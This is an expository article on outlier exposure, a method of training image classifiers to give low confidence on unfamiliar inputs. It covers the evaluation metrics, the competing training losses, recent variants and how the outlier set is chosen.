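# Outlier exposure: training neural networks to give low confidence on unfamiliar inputs

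## What outlier exposure is and how it is measured

Outlier exposure is a method of training neural networks to give low confidence on inputs that fall outside their task. The network trains on labeled examples as usual, and also on a second collection of examples, the outliers, which belong to none of its classes. Training pushes the network toward the right answer on the labeled examples and toward equal probability for every class on the outliers. Nobody can collect in advance every unfamiliar input that a deployed system will receive, so the method is useful only if the low confidence extends to kinds of outlier that were absent from training.

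Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) named the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, and researchers are still developing it. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, credit it with much of the field's recent progress, and note that most later variants still act on the network's outputs and make little use of its internal features.

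### Why a classifier can be confident about nonsense

Most of this research concerns image classifiers, and the problem is easiest to see there. A classifier with $k$ classes ends in $k$ raw numbers, the logits, one for each class. A function called softmax turns the logits $l_1, \dots, l_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{l_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{l_j}}$$

Softmax outputs are all positive and sum to one. A network with ten classes, from airplane to truck, therefore divides all its probability among those ten, even if the picture shows a mountain. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) write in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that softmax "by construction cannot return none of the known classes".

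The probabilities would still sum to one if the network gave each of the ten classes 10%, which would be a sensible output for the mountain. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, explain that such flat outputs are rare because the exponential grows so fast that a small lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. With two classes, a logit lead of three gives a probability of 95%. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top class received 91% on average. Ordinary training does not discourage such high confidence, because every training example has a correct class. It assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution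 Detection*, call the closed-set assumption.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that the probabilities are useful for comparing inputs, even though they should not be taken at face value. The probability of the top class, known as the maximum softmax probability (MSP), tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, even when it is high on both. So one can pick a threshold, accept every input whose MSP is above it and reject the rest. This is the simplest detector in the field, and the original form of outlier exposure is an attempt to improve it.

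### Which inputs count as unfamiliar

Familiar, or in-distribution, data come from the same source and the same classes as the labeled training set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data can differ from the training set in two ways. A semantic shift is a change of class, such as a car shown to a classifier of animals. A covariate shift is a change in the appearance of a known class. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detectors, give the example of a blurry image of a dog, which a good system should still label as a dog. A detector that rejects the image has made a mistake, even though the image is unlike those in the training set.

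Unfamiliar data also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues classify pictures of other objects, such as bottles and apples, from two similar collections (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) as near-OOD. They classify digits, textures and photographs of scenes as far-OOD. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), separates the two by type of shift. Near-OOD data have only a semantic shift, and far-OOD data add an obvious covariate shift. Neither rule works well for ImageNet, because its thousand classes cover so much that it is hard to say what lies far from them. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets by how poorly existing detectors did on them, so the near-OOD sets are harder more or less by definition.

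In outlier exposure, the training outliers usually come from a different dataset than the familiar images. A network can then lower its loss by learning differences in cropping, resolution or style, while learning little about classes. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors tend to overfit this covariate shift between the two datasets.

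### AUROC, and the two meanings of FPR95

Two numbers recur in nearly every paper on the subject. Suppose a detector receives 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar images, with these invented scores:

| MSP | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 18 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that this score rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. Of the 400 possible pairs, 16 are in the wrong order, because each of the two high-scoring unfamiliar images is wrongly ranked against each of the eight familiar images at 0.90 or below. The AUROC is therefore 384/400, or 96%. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC depends on the order of the scores rather than their absolute level, so the digit classifier that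 gave random noise 91% confidence still reached an AUROC of 90% at telling that noise from real digits.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector classifies 95% of one group correctly, then report the error rate on the other group. They differ on which group to hold at 95%.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat the outliers as the positive class. In the example, the detector has to catch 19 of the 20 unfamiliar images, so it must reject every image scored 0.95 or below. It also rejects eight familiar images, which gives an FPR95 of 40%, a rate of false alarms. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats the familiar images as the positive class. The detector then has to accept 19 of the 20 familiar images, so it must accept every image scored 0.90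 or above. It also accepts two unfamiliar images, which gives an FPR95 of 10%, a rate of missed outliers.

So the same scores from one detector give an FPR95 of either 40% or 10%, depending on which class is treated as positive. AUROC does not change, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, because swapping the classes and flipping the sign of the score leaves the order of every pair intact. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) complain that researchers cite one another's papers while switching between the two conventions without saying so. Many later papers fix the acceptance of familiar data at 95%, including the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), but Zhang and colleagues keep the outliers as the positive class.

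FPR95 figures from different papers can look comparable even when they measure different things. For a plain MSP detector on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 34.7%, which is the share of unfamiliar images accepted from one version of Tiny ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues report 34.9%, but their figure is the share of familiar images rejected, averaged over eight test sets.

### From one kind of outlier to many

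Researchers were already training networks to give low confidence on outliers before the end of 2018. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) added to the usual loss a term that grows as the output on an outlier moves away from equal probabilities. They doubted that anyone could collect enough outliers, because the possible ones are nearly endless, so they trained a second network to generate artificial examples close to the edge of the familiar data.

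Their own results show why collected outliers looked unpromising. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as its only outliers, and set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The share of house numbers detected rose from 13.7% to 99.8%, but the share of Tiny ImageNet photographs detected, which were not used in training, fell from 13.6% to 9.9%. The classifier had learned to detect house numbers but not unfamiliar images in general. Reversing the datasets worked better, evidently because everyday photographs are more varied than house numbers. A house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers detected all of the Tiny ImageNet images, up from 49.0%.

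Dhamija and colleagues trained on a similar target because an unknown input gives no grounds for favoring any class, so the right output is equal probabilities. They trained a digit classifier with Latin letters as outliers and tested it on Devanagari characters. They call outliers that are available in training "known unknowns" and those that appear only at test time "unknown unknowns".

The main additions by Hendrycks and colleagues in December 2018 were a better supply of outliers and a stricter test. They took the outliers from large collections of real, varied data, hoping the variety would keep the network from relying on one narrow cue. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they did not tune the method separately for each test set. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes such a collection as a stand-in for the unknown data a network will encounter in deployment, and gives an example where it is hard to obtain.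 Recordings of a healthy factory machine are easy to collect, but recordings of defects are scarce because defects are rare.

### One step of training

For a classifier, a training step goes like this. Take a batch of labeled familiar images, run it through the network, and compute the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Then take a batch of outliers, which need no labels, and run it through the same network. Here the loss is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution: for each of the $k$ classes, take minus the logarithm of its probability, and average the results. Multiply the outlier loss by a weight $\lambda$, add it to the ordinary loss, and update the network to reduce the sum. With $f_c(x)$ for the probability that the network gives to class $c$ on input $x$, the objective is

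$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log f_c(x')\Big]$$

where $D_{\text{in}}$ is the familiar data and $D_{\text{out}}$ the auxiliary outlier set.

Suppose there are ten classes, and the network gives a familiar cat a probability of 0.8 for "cat". Its loss is $-\ln 0.8$, about 0.22. On an outlier, the network gives one class 0.91 and each of the other nine 0.01, so the outlier loss is about 4.15. The lowest possible outlier loss is $\ln 10$, about 2.30, which the network would reach by giving every class the same probability. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the total loss is $0.22 + 0.5 \times 4.15$, about 2.30, and most of the remaining possible reduction would come from making the output on the outlier more even.

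After training, the classifier still has the same $k$ outputs, and the detector is still the MSP with a threshold. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on images of plant disease, contrasts this with adding an explicit class for outliers, which changes the output space.

Hendrycks and colleagues define outlier exposure generally, as adding $\lambda$ times an outlier loss to the original loss of any task. They leave the choice of outlier loss to whoever applies the method, because it should match the score that the detector will use. The uniform target is one option, and detectors that use a reject class or an energy score lead to different losses.

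### The original image experiment

The 2018 experiment used five sets of familiar images: SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet (200 object classes) and Places365 (365 scene types). The outliers for the first three came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Tiny ImageNet and Places365 need higher resolution, so their outliers came from ImageNet-22K, which has roughly 22,000 classes.

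Hendrycks and colleagues took normally trained classifiers and fine-tuned copies of them with outliers, usually for ten passes over the familiar data. They used $\lambda = 0.5$ throughout. They chose this value without using the test outliers, relying instead on a separate validation set made largely by distorting familiar images, such as by shuffling patches, inverting colors or averaging two pictures into one. They then measured each detector on eight or nine unfamiliar test sets, ranging from pure noise to photographs of neighboring classes, and averaged the results over ten runs. FPR95 here is the share of familiar images rejected when the detector catches 95% of the outliers.

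| Familiar data | FPR95, MSP alone | FPR95, with outlier exposure | AUROC, MSP alone | AUROC, with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

Fine-tuning with outliers raised the classification error on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training from scratch with outliers gave a lower error (4.26%) and a lower FPR95 (6.15%), but it took more time and sometimes more memory, so the main experiment used fine-tuning.

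These are large gains, though the averages make the method look somewhat better than it is. Three of the eight test sets for CIFAR-10 are synthetic noise or blobs, on which FPR95 falls below 1%. On the five sets of real images, the mean still falls substantially, from about 40% to about 15%. For Places365, FPR95 averages 28.2% but ranges from zero, on icons and house numbers, to 87.5%.

The separation between training and test outliers can also be incomplete. For the CIFAR experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues removed images that also appear in CIFAR from the outlier set, but other pictures of the same kinds of object may well have remained. Zhang and colleagues later required that training and test outliers share no categories. They acknowledged that the first OpenOOD release had broken this rule, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

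The hardest cases are those where the outliers differ from the familiar data only in class. With Places365 as the familiar data and scenes from 69 other categories as the test outliers, outlier exposure didn't improve FPR95, which went from 87.3% to 87.5%. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, it fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. Other cases of this kind improved more. FPR95 fell from 43.5% to 28.0% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and from 67.3% to 11.6% for Tiny ImageNet against the 800 remaining classes of ImageNet-1K. But in the Tiny ImageNet case, the training outliers came from other classes of ImageNet itself, so they were very similar to the test outliers.

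## The training losses: uniform targets, reject classes and energy margins

Outlier exposure barely improved detection on some of the hardest test sets, where the outliers differed from the familiar images only in class. The uniform target is one possible explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues left the choice of outlier loss open, and researchers have since tried several other losses.

### The uniform target

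The earlier outlier, which receives a probability of 0.91 for one of ten classes and 0.01 for each of the others, has a loss of 4.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Almost all of that loss comes from the nine small probabilities. The minimum loss is 2.30 nats, so training can remove at most 1.85. This difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution and the network's output, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

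The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_c - 1/k$. Here it is 0.81 for the leading class and $-0.09$ for each of the others. A step of gradient descent on the logits therefore lowers the leading logit and raises each of the other nine by a ninth as much. The gradient is zero only when all ten logits are equal. Their common value doesn't matter, since ten logits of zero give the same probabilities and the same loss as ten logits of five.

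### A class for everything else

An alternative to the uniform target is to give the classifier an extra output, the reject class, and label every outlier with it. Lee and colleagues tried this in 2017 and got worse results than with the uniform target. Dhamija and colleagues objected that a reject class forces all unknown inputs into one region of the network's feature space, although they have little in common.

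Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, defend the reject class for the case that Lee and colleagues considered, where the training outliers lie close to the edge of the familiar data. Their argument concerns networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each one every logit is a linear function of the input. An input moved far enough in any direction enters a region that extends to infinity, where the logit with the steepest slope eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin. Suppose two logits grow as $2t$ and $t$, where $t$ is the distance. The softmax gives the leading class 73% at $t = 1$ and 99.995% at $t = 10$.

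Confidence stays low far from the training data only if at least two logits tie for the steepest slope in every outer region. Uniform targets on outliers near the edge do not enforce these ties. A reject class does not need them. If the reject logit has the steepest slope in every outer region, the network rejects distant inputs with high confidence.

Vernekar and colleagues tested this on points in a plane, with two familiar clusters and training outliers placed just around them. The classifier with uniform targets was highly confident on many distant points, while the one with a reject class rejected them. When they spread the training outliers over the whole test area, both methods worked and neither was clearly better. This second case is closer to outlier exposure with a large, varied collection. The argument is also weaker for images, because pixel values are bounded and no image is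 infinitely far away. Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee training will make the reject logit the steepest everywhere.

Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, then tested the reject class on real images with real outliers. Their objective is ordinary cross-entropy over $k+1$ classes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[-\log f_{k+1}(x')\big]$$

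The reject-class method has no weight $\lambda$ to tune. The detector rejects an input when the probability of class $k+1$ exceeds a threshold. Thulasidasan and colleagues concede that the extra class could in theory capture only inputs whose features line up with its weights, but they found that it worked well in practice. They used 100,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and the threshold set to detect 95% of Places365 images, the reject class wrongly rejected 0.2% of familiar images (its FPR95), compared with 17.3% for outlier exposure. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the rates were 23.4% and 49.8%. The two methods were about equal at telling house numbers from CIFAR-100, where the reject class had a slightly better FPR95 and a slightly worse AUROC.

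Part of this large gap may come from other details of training, because Thulasidasan and colleagues compared their own networks with the published figures for outlier exposure and did not retrain networks with that method.

### Energy margins

The uniform target and the reject class both act on probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that the overall level of the logits is informative too. They measure it with the energy score,

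$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_{c=1}^{k} e^{l_c}$$

which is close to minus the largest logit when one logit dominates. The logarithm of the MSP equals $E(x)$ plus the largest logit. On familiar inputs the largest logit tends to be higher and the energy lower, so in the MSP the two differences partly cancel. Liu and colleagues give an example from a CIFAR-10 classifier trained without outliers. A familiar image and a picture of a house number had MSPs of 1.00 and 0.99, which are nearly impossible to separate, but their energies were $-11.19$ and $-7.11$.

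Energy can serve as a score for any trained classifier. Liu and colleagues also train with it, by adding to the classification loss (with a weight of 0.1) two squared hinge terms, which are zero on one side of a margin and grow quadratically on the other:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2\big]$$

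Familiar inputs incur a loss when their energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$, and outliers when theirs is below $m_{\text{out}}$. With $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$, the familiar image above would have a loss of $11.81^2$, about 139, and the house number, if it were a training outlier, a loss of $2.11^2$, about 4.5. (The paper prints the candidate values for the two margins the wrong way round, evidently by mistake, since the familiar margin has to be the lower one.)

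Liu and colleagues found that training was more stable with separate fixed margins for familiar and outlier energies than with a single margin on the difference between them. With the single margin, the difference could stabilize while the energies themselves did not.

"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" compared energy training with outlier exposure, using the same outliers, learning rate and batch size for both. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Averaged over six test sets, it fell from 8.5% with outlier exposure to 3.3% with energy training for CIFAR-10, and from 58.1% to 47.6% for CIFAR-100.

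Later comparisons have not reproduced this advantage. Shen and colleagues report worse results for energy training than for outlier exposure, at 18.2% against 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 66.9% against 61.9% on ImageNet-1K. Their CIFAR-10 outliers came from Tiny ImageNet, whereas Liu and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, so the ranking of the two losses may well depend on the outliers or on tuning.

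### The ideal solution of each loss

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) works out what each loss would produce with unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. For an input $x$ drawn from a mixture of familiar data and training outliers, let $p(i|x)$ be the probability that $x$ is familiar, and let $p(c|x,i)$ be the probability that it belongs to class $c$ if it is familiar.

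With the uniform target, the label for $x$ is class $c$ with probability $p(i|x)\,p(c|x,i)$, and with probability $1 - p(i|x)$ the target is $1/k$ for every class. Cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the average target, so the ideal output is

$$f^*_c(x) = p(i|x)\,p(c|x,i) + \frac{1 - p(i|x)}{k}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the ratio of outliers to familiar inputs in the imagined stream. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5, which corresponds to one outlier for every two familiar inputs.

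With a reject class, the ideal probability of each known class is $p(i|x)\,p(c|x,i)$, and the reject class gets the remainder, $1 - p(i|x)$.

With energy margins, the expected loss at $x$ is $p(i|x)(E - m_{\text{in}})^2 + (1 - p(i|x))(m_{\text{out}} - E)^2$ for any energy between the margins. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$E^*(x) = p(i|x)\,m_{\text{in}} + (1 - p(i|x))\,m_{\text{out}}$$

so the ideal energy falls in a straight line from $m_{\text{out}}$ to $m_{\text{in}}$ as $p(i|x)$ rises from zero to one. The network can reach it without any cost to classification, because adding the same number to every logit changes the energy and leaves the class probabilities alone.

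AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how a score ranks inputs, so two scores are equivalent if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. By this standard the ideal solutions yield only three different scores:

$$s_1(x) = p(i|x)$$

$$s_2(x) = p(i|x)\,\max_c p(c|x,i)$$

$$s_3(x) = p(i|x)\Big[\max_c p(c|x,i) - \frac{1}{k}\Big] + \frac{1}{k}$$

Energy training leads to $s_1$, as does training with a reject class if the detector uses the reject probability. If the detector instead uses the highest probability among the known classes, the same reject-class network yields $s_2$. Standard OE, with the MSP as its detector, leads to $s_3$.

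The scores can rank inputs differently. Suppose there are ten classes and two inputs. Input A is equally likely to be an outlier or a familiar image, but if it is familiar, its class is fairly clear. Input B is almost certainly familiar, but it could belong to either of two classes.

| | Probability of being familiar | Top class probability, if familiar | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
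| Input A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| Input B | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.900 | 0.459 | 0.469 |

$s_1$ and $s_2$ rank B as more familiar, but $s_3$ ranks A as more familiar. Subtracting $1/k$ inside the bracket gives the classifier's certainty more influence. This effect shrinks as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes and the same probabilities, $s_3$ also ranks B as more familiar.

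If novel test inputs came from the same distribution as the training outliers, $s_1$ would be the best possible score. They usually don't, and $p(i|x)$ can then be unreliable because it only compares the familiar data with the training outliers. The scores $s_2$ and $s_3$ depend less on the choice of outliers because they also use the classifier. But if a familiar input could equally well belong to any class, the bracket in $s_3$ is zero and $s_3$ equals $1/k$ however large $p(i|x)$ is, so the input gets the same score as an outlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend $s_2$ as the safest choice when little is known about the test data, though they leave open whether it has comparable weaknesses.

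The analysis also covers detectors that use no collected outliers and instead estimate an input's density, meaning how common it is among familiar data. An ideal density estimate ranks inputs in the same order as a binary classifier trained to separate familiar images from uniform noise. Noise is a poor substitute for photographs of other objects, which helps explain why density estimates tend to be weak detectors. In this analysis, much of the difference between methods comes from the choice of outliers.

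### The losses under the same training

An ideal solution describes a limit that real networks may be far from, so Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained the methods with the same architecture, schedule and data augmentation, using OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as outliers. They added a simple baseline called a shared discriminator, an extra output trained to distinguish familiar images from outliers. It uses the same internal features as the classifier but has a separate loss. The table shows FPR95 averaged over seven test sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100.

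| Training and score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, MSP | 53.0% | 67.6% |
| Uniform target, $s_3$ | 15.2% | 35.0% |
| Energy margins, $s_1$ | 18.6% | 35.9% |
| Reject class, $s_1$ | 18.8% | 31.1% |
| Reject class, $s_2$ | 16.5% | 33.3% |
| Shared discriminator, $s_1$ | 19.6% | 31.9% |
| Shared discriminator and classifier, $s_2$ | 16.0% | 33.0% |

Training with any of these losses works far better than training without outliers, and the differences between the losses are much smaller than that improvement. Over five combinations of familiar data and outliers, the mean FPR95 was 60.8% without outliers and between 18.4% and 19.6% for every version except energy training, which Bitterwolf and colleagues left out of this average. The energy row is also less comparable than the others, because they only fine-tuned that network, for ten passes over the data.

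However, the averages don't show that the better score depends on the test. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the reject-class network accepted 11.6% of house numbers under $s_1$ and 37.1% under $s_2$. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the test novelty, it accepted 72.0% under $s_1$ and 55.2% under $s_2$. An ordinary classifier trained without outliers accepted 60.4% on this near-OOD test, so it did better than the reject-class network scored by reject probability. The 72.0% and 55.2% came from the same network, which suggests that the choice of score can matter more than the choice of loss.

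Sharing features between the discriminator and the classifier also helped. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained them as two separate networks and combined them with $s_3$, FPR95 was 21.4% on CIFAR-10 and 41.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 16.1% and 33.1% for the shared version.

### Softer targets for outliers

Two papers from 2026 argue that the loss still matters. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that the uniform target ignores how an outlier relates to the known classes. A school bus looks more like a truck than like a cat, and they argue that training a network to give both classes equal probability makes it worse at separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

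Their method, adaptive confidence outlier exposure, builds the target from the network's own prediction. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$ greater than one and applies softmax, which flattens the probabilities but keeps their order. In the earlier example, with 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the others, a temperature of 2 gives a target of about 0.51 for the leading class and 0.054 for each of the rest. The derivative for the leading logit drops from 0.81 to about 0.40, so training still lowers the network's confidence on the outlier, but more gently. An infinite temperature would restore the uniform target, while a temperature of one would make the target equal to the prediction and the derivative zero.

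The method learns $T$ during training, but the detector does not use it. One loss term pulls the flattened prediction toward uniform, and a second pulls the raw prediction toward the flattened one. In the experiments, $T$ settled between 1.5 and 2 and then declined toward the end of training.

Wan and colleagues report these FPR95 figures for a ResNet-18 network when they train the weights and the temperature together:

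| Familiar data | Near-OOD, uniform target | Near-OOD, AOE | Far-OOD, uniform target | Far-OOD, AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 17.4% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7% | 30.1% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | 52.6% | 50.8% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

Most of the gains are about two points or less. The abstract gives slightly larger gains for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 because each of its figures comes from the better of two training variants. The one large gain, on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, shrinks with other architectures. With a WideResNet, FPR95 falls only from 36.3% to 35.0%, so switching from a ResNet-18 to a WideResNet with the plain uniform target helped more than changing the loss on the ResNet-18.

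The resemblance between outliers and classes also probably doesn't explain all of that large gain. As a control, Wan and colleagues gave the outliers random soft labels, which carry no information about resemblance. FPR95 on the same far-OOD data still fell to 50.2%, about half of the improvement, although the results varied a lot between runs. On CIFAR-10, random labels did worse than uniform targets on far-OOD data, which fits their resemblance explanation better. Their theoretical case is weaker because it relies on an upper bound on the gap between the average scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and a smaller upper bound doesn't show that the actual gap is smaller.

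Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage over the uniform target fades when the training outliers have little to do with the known classes, because the network's softened predictions for them are then nearly uniform anyway.

### Separate subspaces for familiar data and outliers

Shen and colleagues move the outlier loss from the outputs into the network's internal features. Their method, RecOE, takes the feature vector just before the final layer, scales it to length one and subtracts an average. It then learns two subspaces, one for familiar data and one for outliers. A subspace is a flat slice through the feature space with fewer dimensions, like a plane through a room. Projecting a vector onto it loses whatever part of the vector points out of the slice, and the squared length of that part is the reconstruction error:

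$$E_j(x) = \lVert z_j - U_j U_j^{\top} z_j \rVert^2$$

Here $j$ is either "in" or "aux" (for the auxiliary outliers), $z_j$ is the centered feature vector, and the columns of $U_j$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The score is $E_{\text{aux}}(x) - E_{\text{in}}(x)$, which is high when the familiar subspace fits better. For example, suppose the familiar subspace is the horizontal axis of a plane and the outlier subspace is the vertical axis. The vector $(0.8, 0.6)$ has an error of 0.36 for the familiar subspace and 0.64 for the outlier subspace, so its score is 0.28 and it counts as fairly familiar.

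The training loss adds three terms to the classification loss. The first lowers each group's error in its own subspace, the second penalizes errors below a margin in the opposite subspace, and a small third term penalizes directions the subspaces share. Training updates the network's weights and the subspaces together, so the features adapt to make the two groups separable.

RecOE's gains are much larger than AOE's. It lowered FPR95 from 13.8% with standard OE to 4.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 61.9% to 36.3% on ImageNet-1K. Each training pass on CIFAR-10 took 18% longer. On near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, RecOE's FPR95 was 41.2%, against 63.3% for the strongest earlier outlier-exposure method in the comparison. On far-OOD data it was 31.5%, slightly worse than the 27.9% of Mahalanobis++, which measures distances in the features of an ordinary classifier and needs no outliers.

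Shen and colleagues also tested a version with only the familiar subspace, which reached 38.2% on ImageNet-1K, so most of the gain does not require a separate model of the outliers. This is somewhat reassuring, because a subspace fitted to one collection of outliers may not describe others.

These results don't contradict Bitterwolf and colleagues, whose equivalences concern ideal solutions and whose experiments covered losses on a network's outputs. After a finite amount of training, features might give a better estimate of familiarity. But neither 2026 paper compares its method with the shared discriminator, the natural test of whether the new losses add anything.

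RecOE's results were mixed when Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet-1K classes as familiar data and 800 others as outliers. Compared with standard OE, RecOE improved FPR95 from 69.2% to 63.6% but lowered AUROC from 85.8% to 80.8%. They emphasize the better FPR95, which describes a single threshold. AUROC measures the ranking of all pairs of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and that overall ranking got worse. The cause is unclear because this experiment has different outliers and a tenth as many familiar classes as the main one. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for kinds of outlier that were absent from training.

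## Choosing, mining and diversifying the outlier set

The losses that Bitterwolf and colleagues compared performed about equally well. The choice of outliers matters far more, and a badly chosen set can make the method useless.

### Variety and size in the original experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues tried the simplest source of outliers, familiar images with random noise added. The network quickly memorized the noise pattern, which was enough to lower the outlier loss, so training did not push it to learn anything else. It detected new outliers no better than before.

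They then varied the number of classes in the outlier set, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and taking outliers from 10, 30 or 50 of the classes in CIFAR-100. They report these results as AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of rejected inputs that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector rejects. Rejecting more inputs raises recall and usually lowers precision, and AUPR is the average precision across all levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common outliers are. These tests had one outlier for every five familiar images, so guessing would give an AUPR of about 17%.

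| Outliers in training | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 78.5% |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.1% |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.3% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5% |

Ten classes gave more than half the improvement that the web collection gave, and going from 30 classes to 50 added almost nothing. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the sets with more classes were also larger, unless Hendrycks and colleagues held the total number of images fixed.

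Two other results separate the effect of variety from that of size more clearly, because both outlier sets contained 50,000 images. Detection hardly improved when the CIFAR-10 training images served as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier. But a sample from 80 Million Tiny Images worked almost as well as the much larger sample used in the main experiments, which was only about 1% of the collection.

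Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, offer a theoretical explanation. They call one outlier set more diverse than another if it contains all the same classes and some new ones. Let $\mathcal{H}^*_{\text{aux}}$ be the detectors that make the fewest errors on the familiar data and the original outliers, and let $\mathcal{H}^*_{\text{div}}$ be the same for the more diverse set. Their bound on a detector's error at test time includes a term for the gap between training outliers and test novelty, and they show that

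$$\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}^*_{\text{div}}} \epsilon(h, h^*) \;\le\; \sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}^*_{\text{aux}}} \epsilon(h, h^*)$$

where $h^*$ is an ideal detector for the test data and $\epsilon$ is the share of test inputs on which two detectors disagree. Suppose the only training outliers are bottles. A detector that rejects bottles but accepts apples does as well in training as one that rejects both. Adding apples to the outliers eliminates the first detector, so the worst remaining candidate can only be better or the same.

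This result is fairly weak. The inequality holds even if enlarging the outlier set brings no improvement, and there was roughly none between 30 and 50 classes. It also compares a set only with an enlarged version of itself, so a practitioner cannot use it to choose between two different collections.

### The loss of the standard collection

Researchers at MIT assembled 80 Million Tiny Images automatically, by searching the web for nouns from a dictionary database. They withdrew the dataset in 2020 after other researchers found slurs among its category names and offensive pictures among its images. The images were too small and too numerous for anyone to check by hand.

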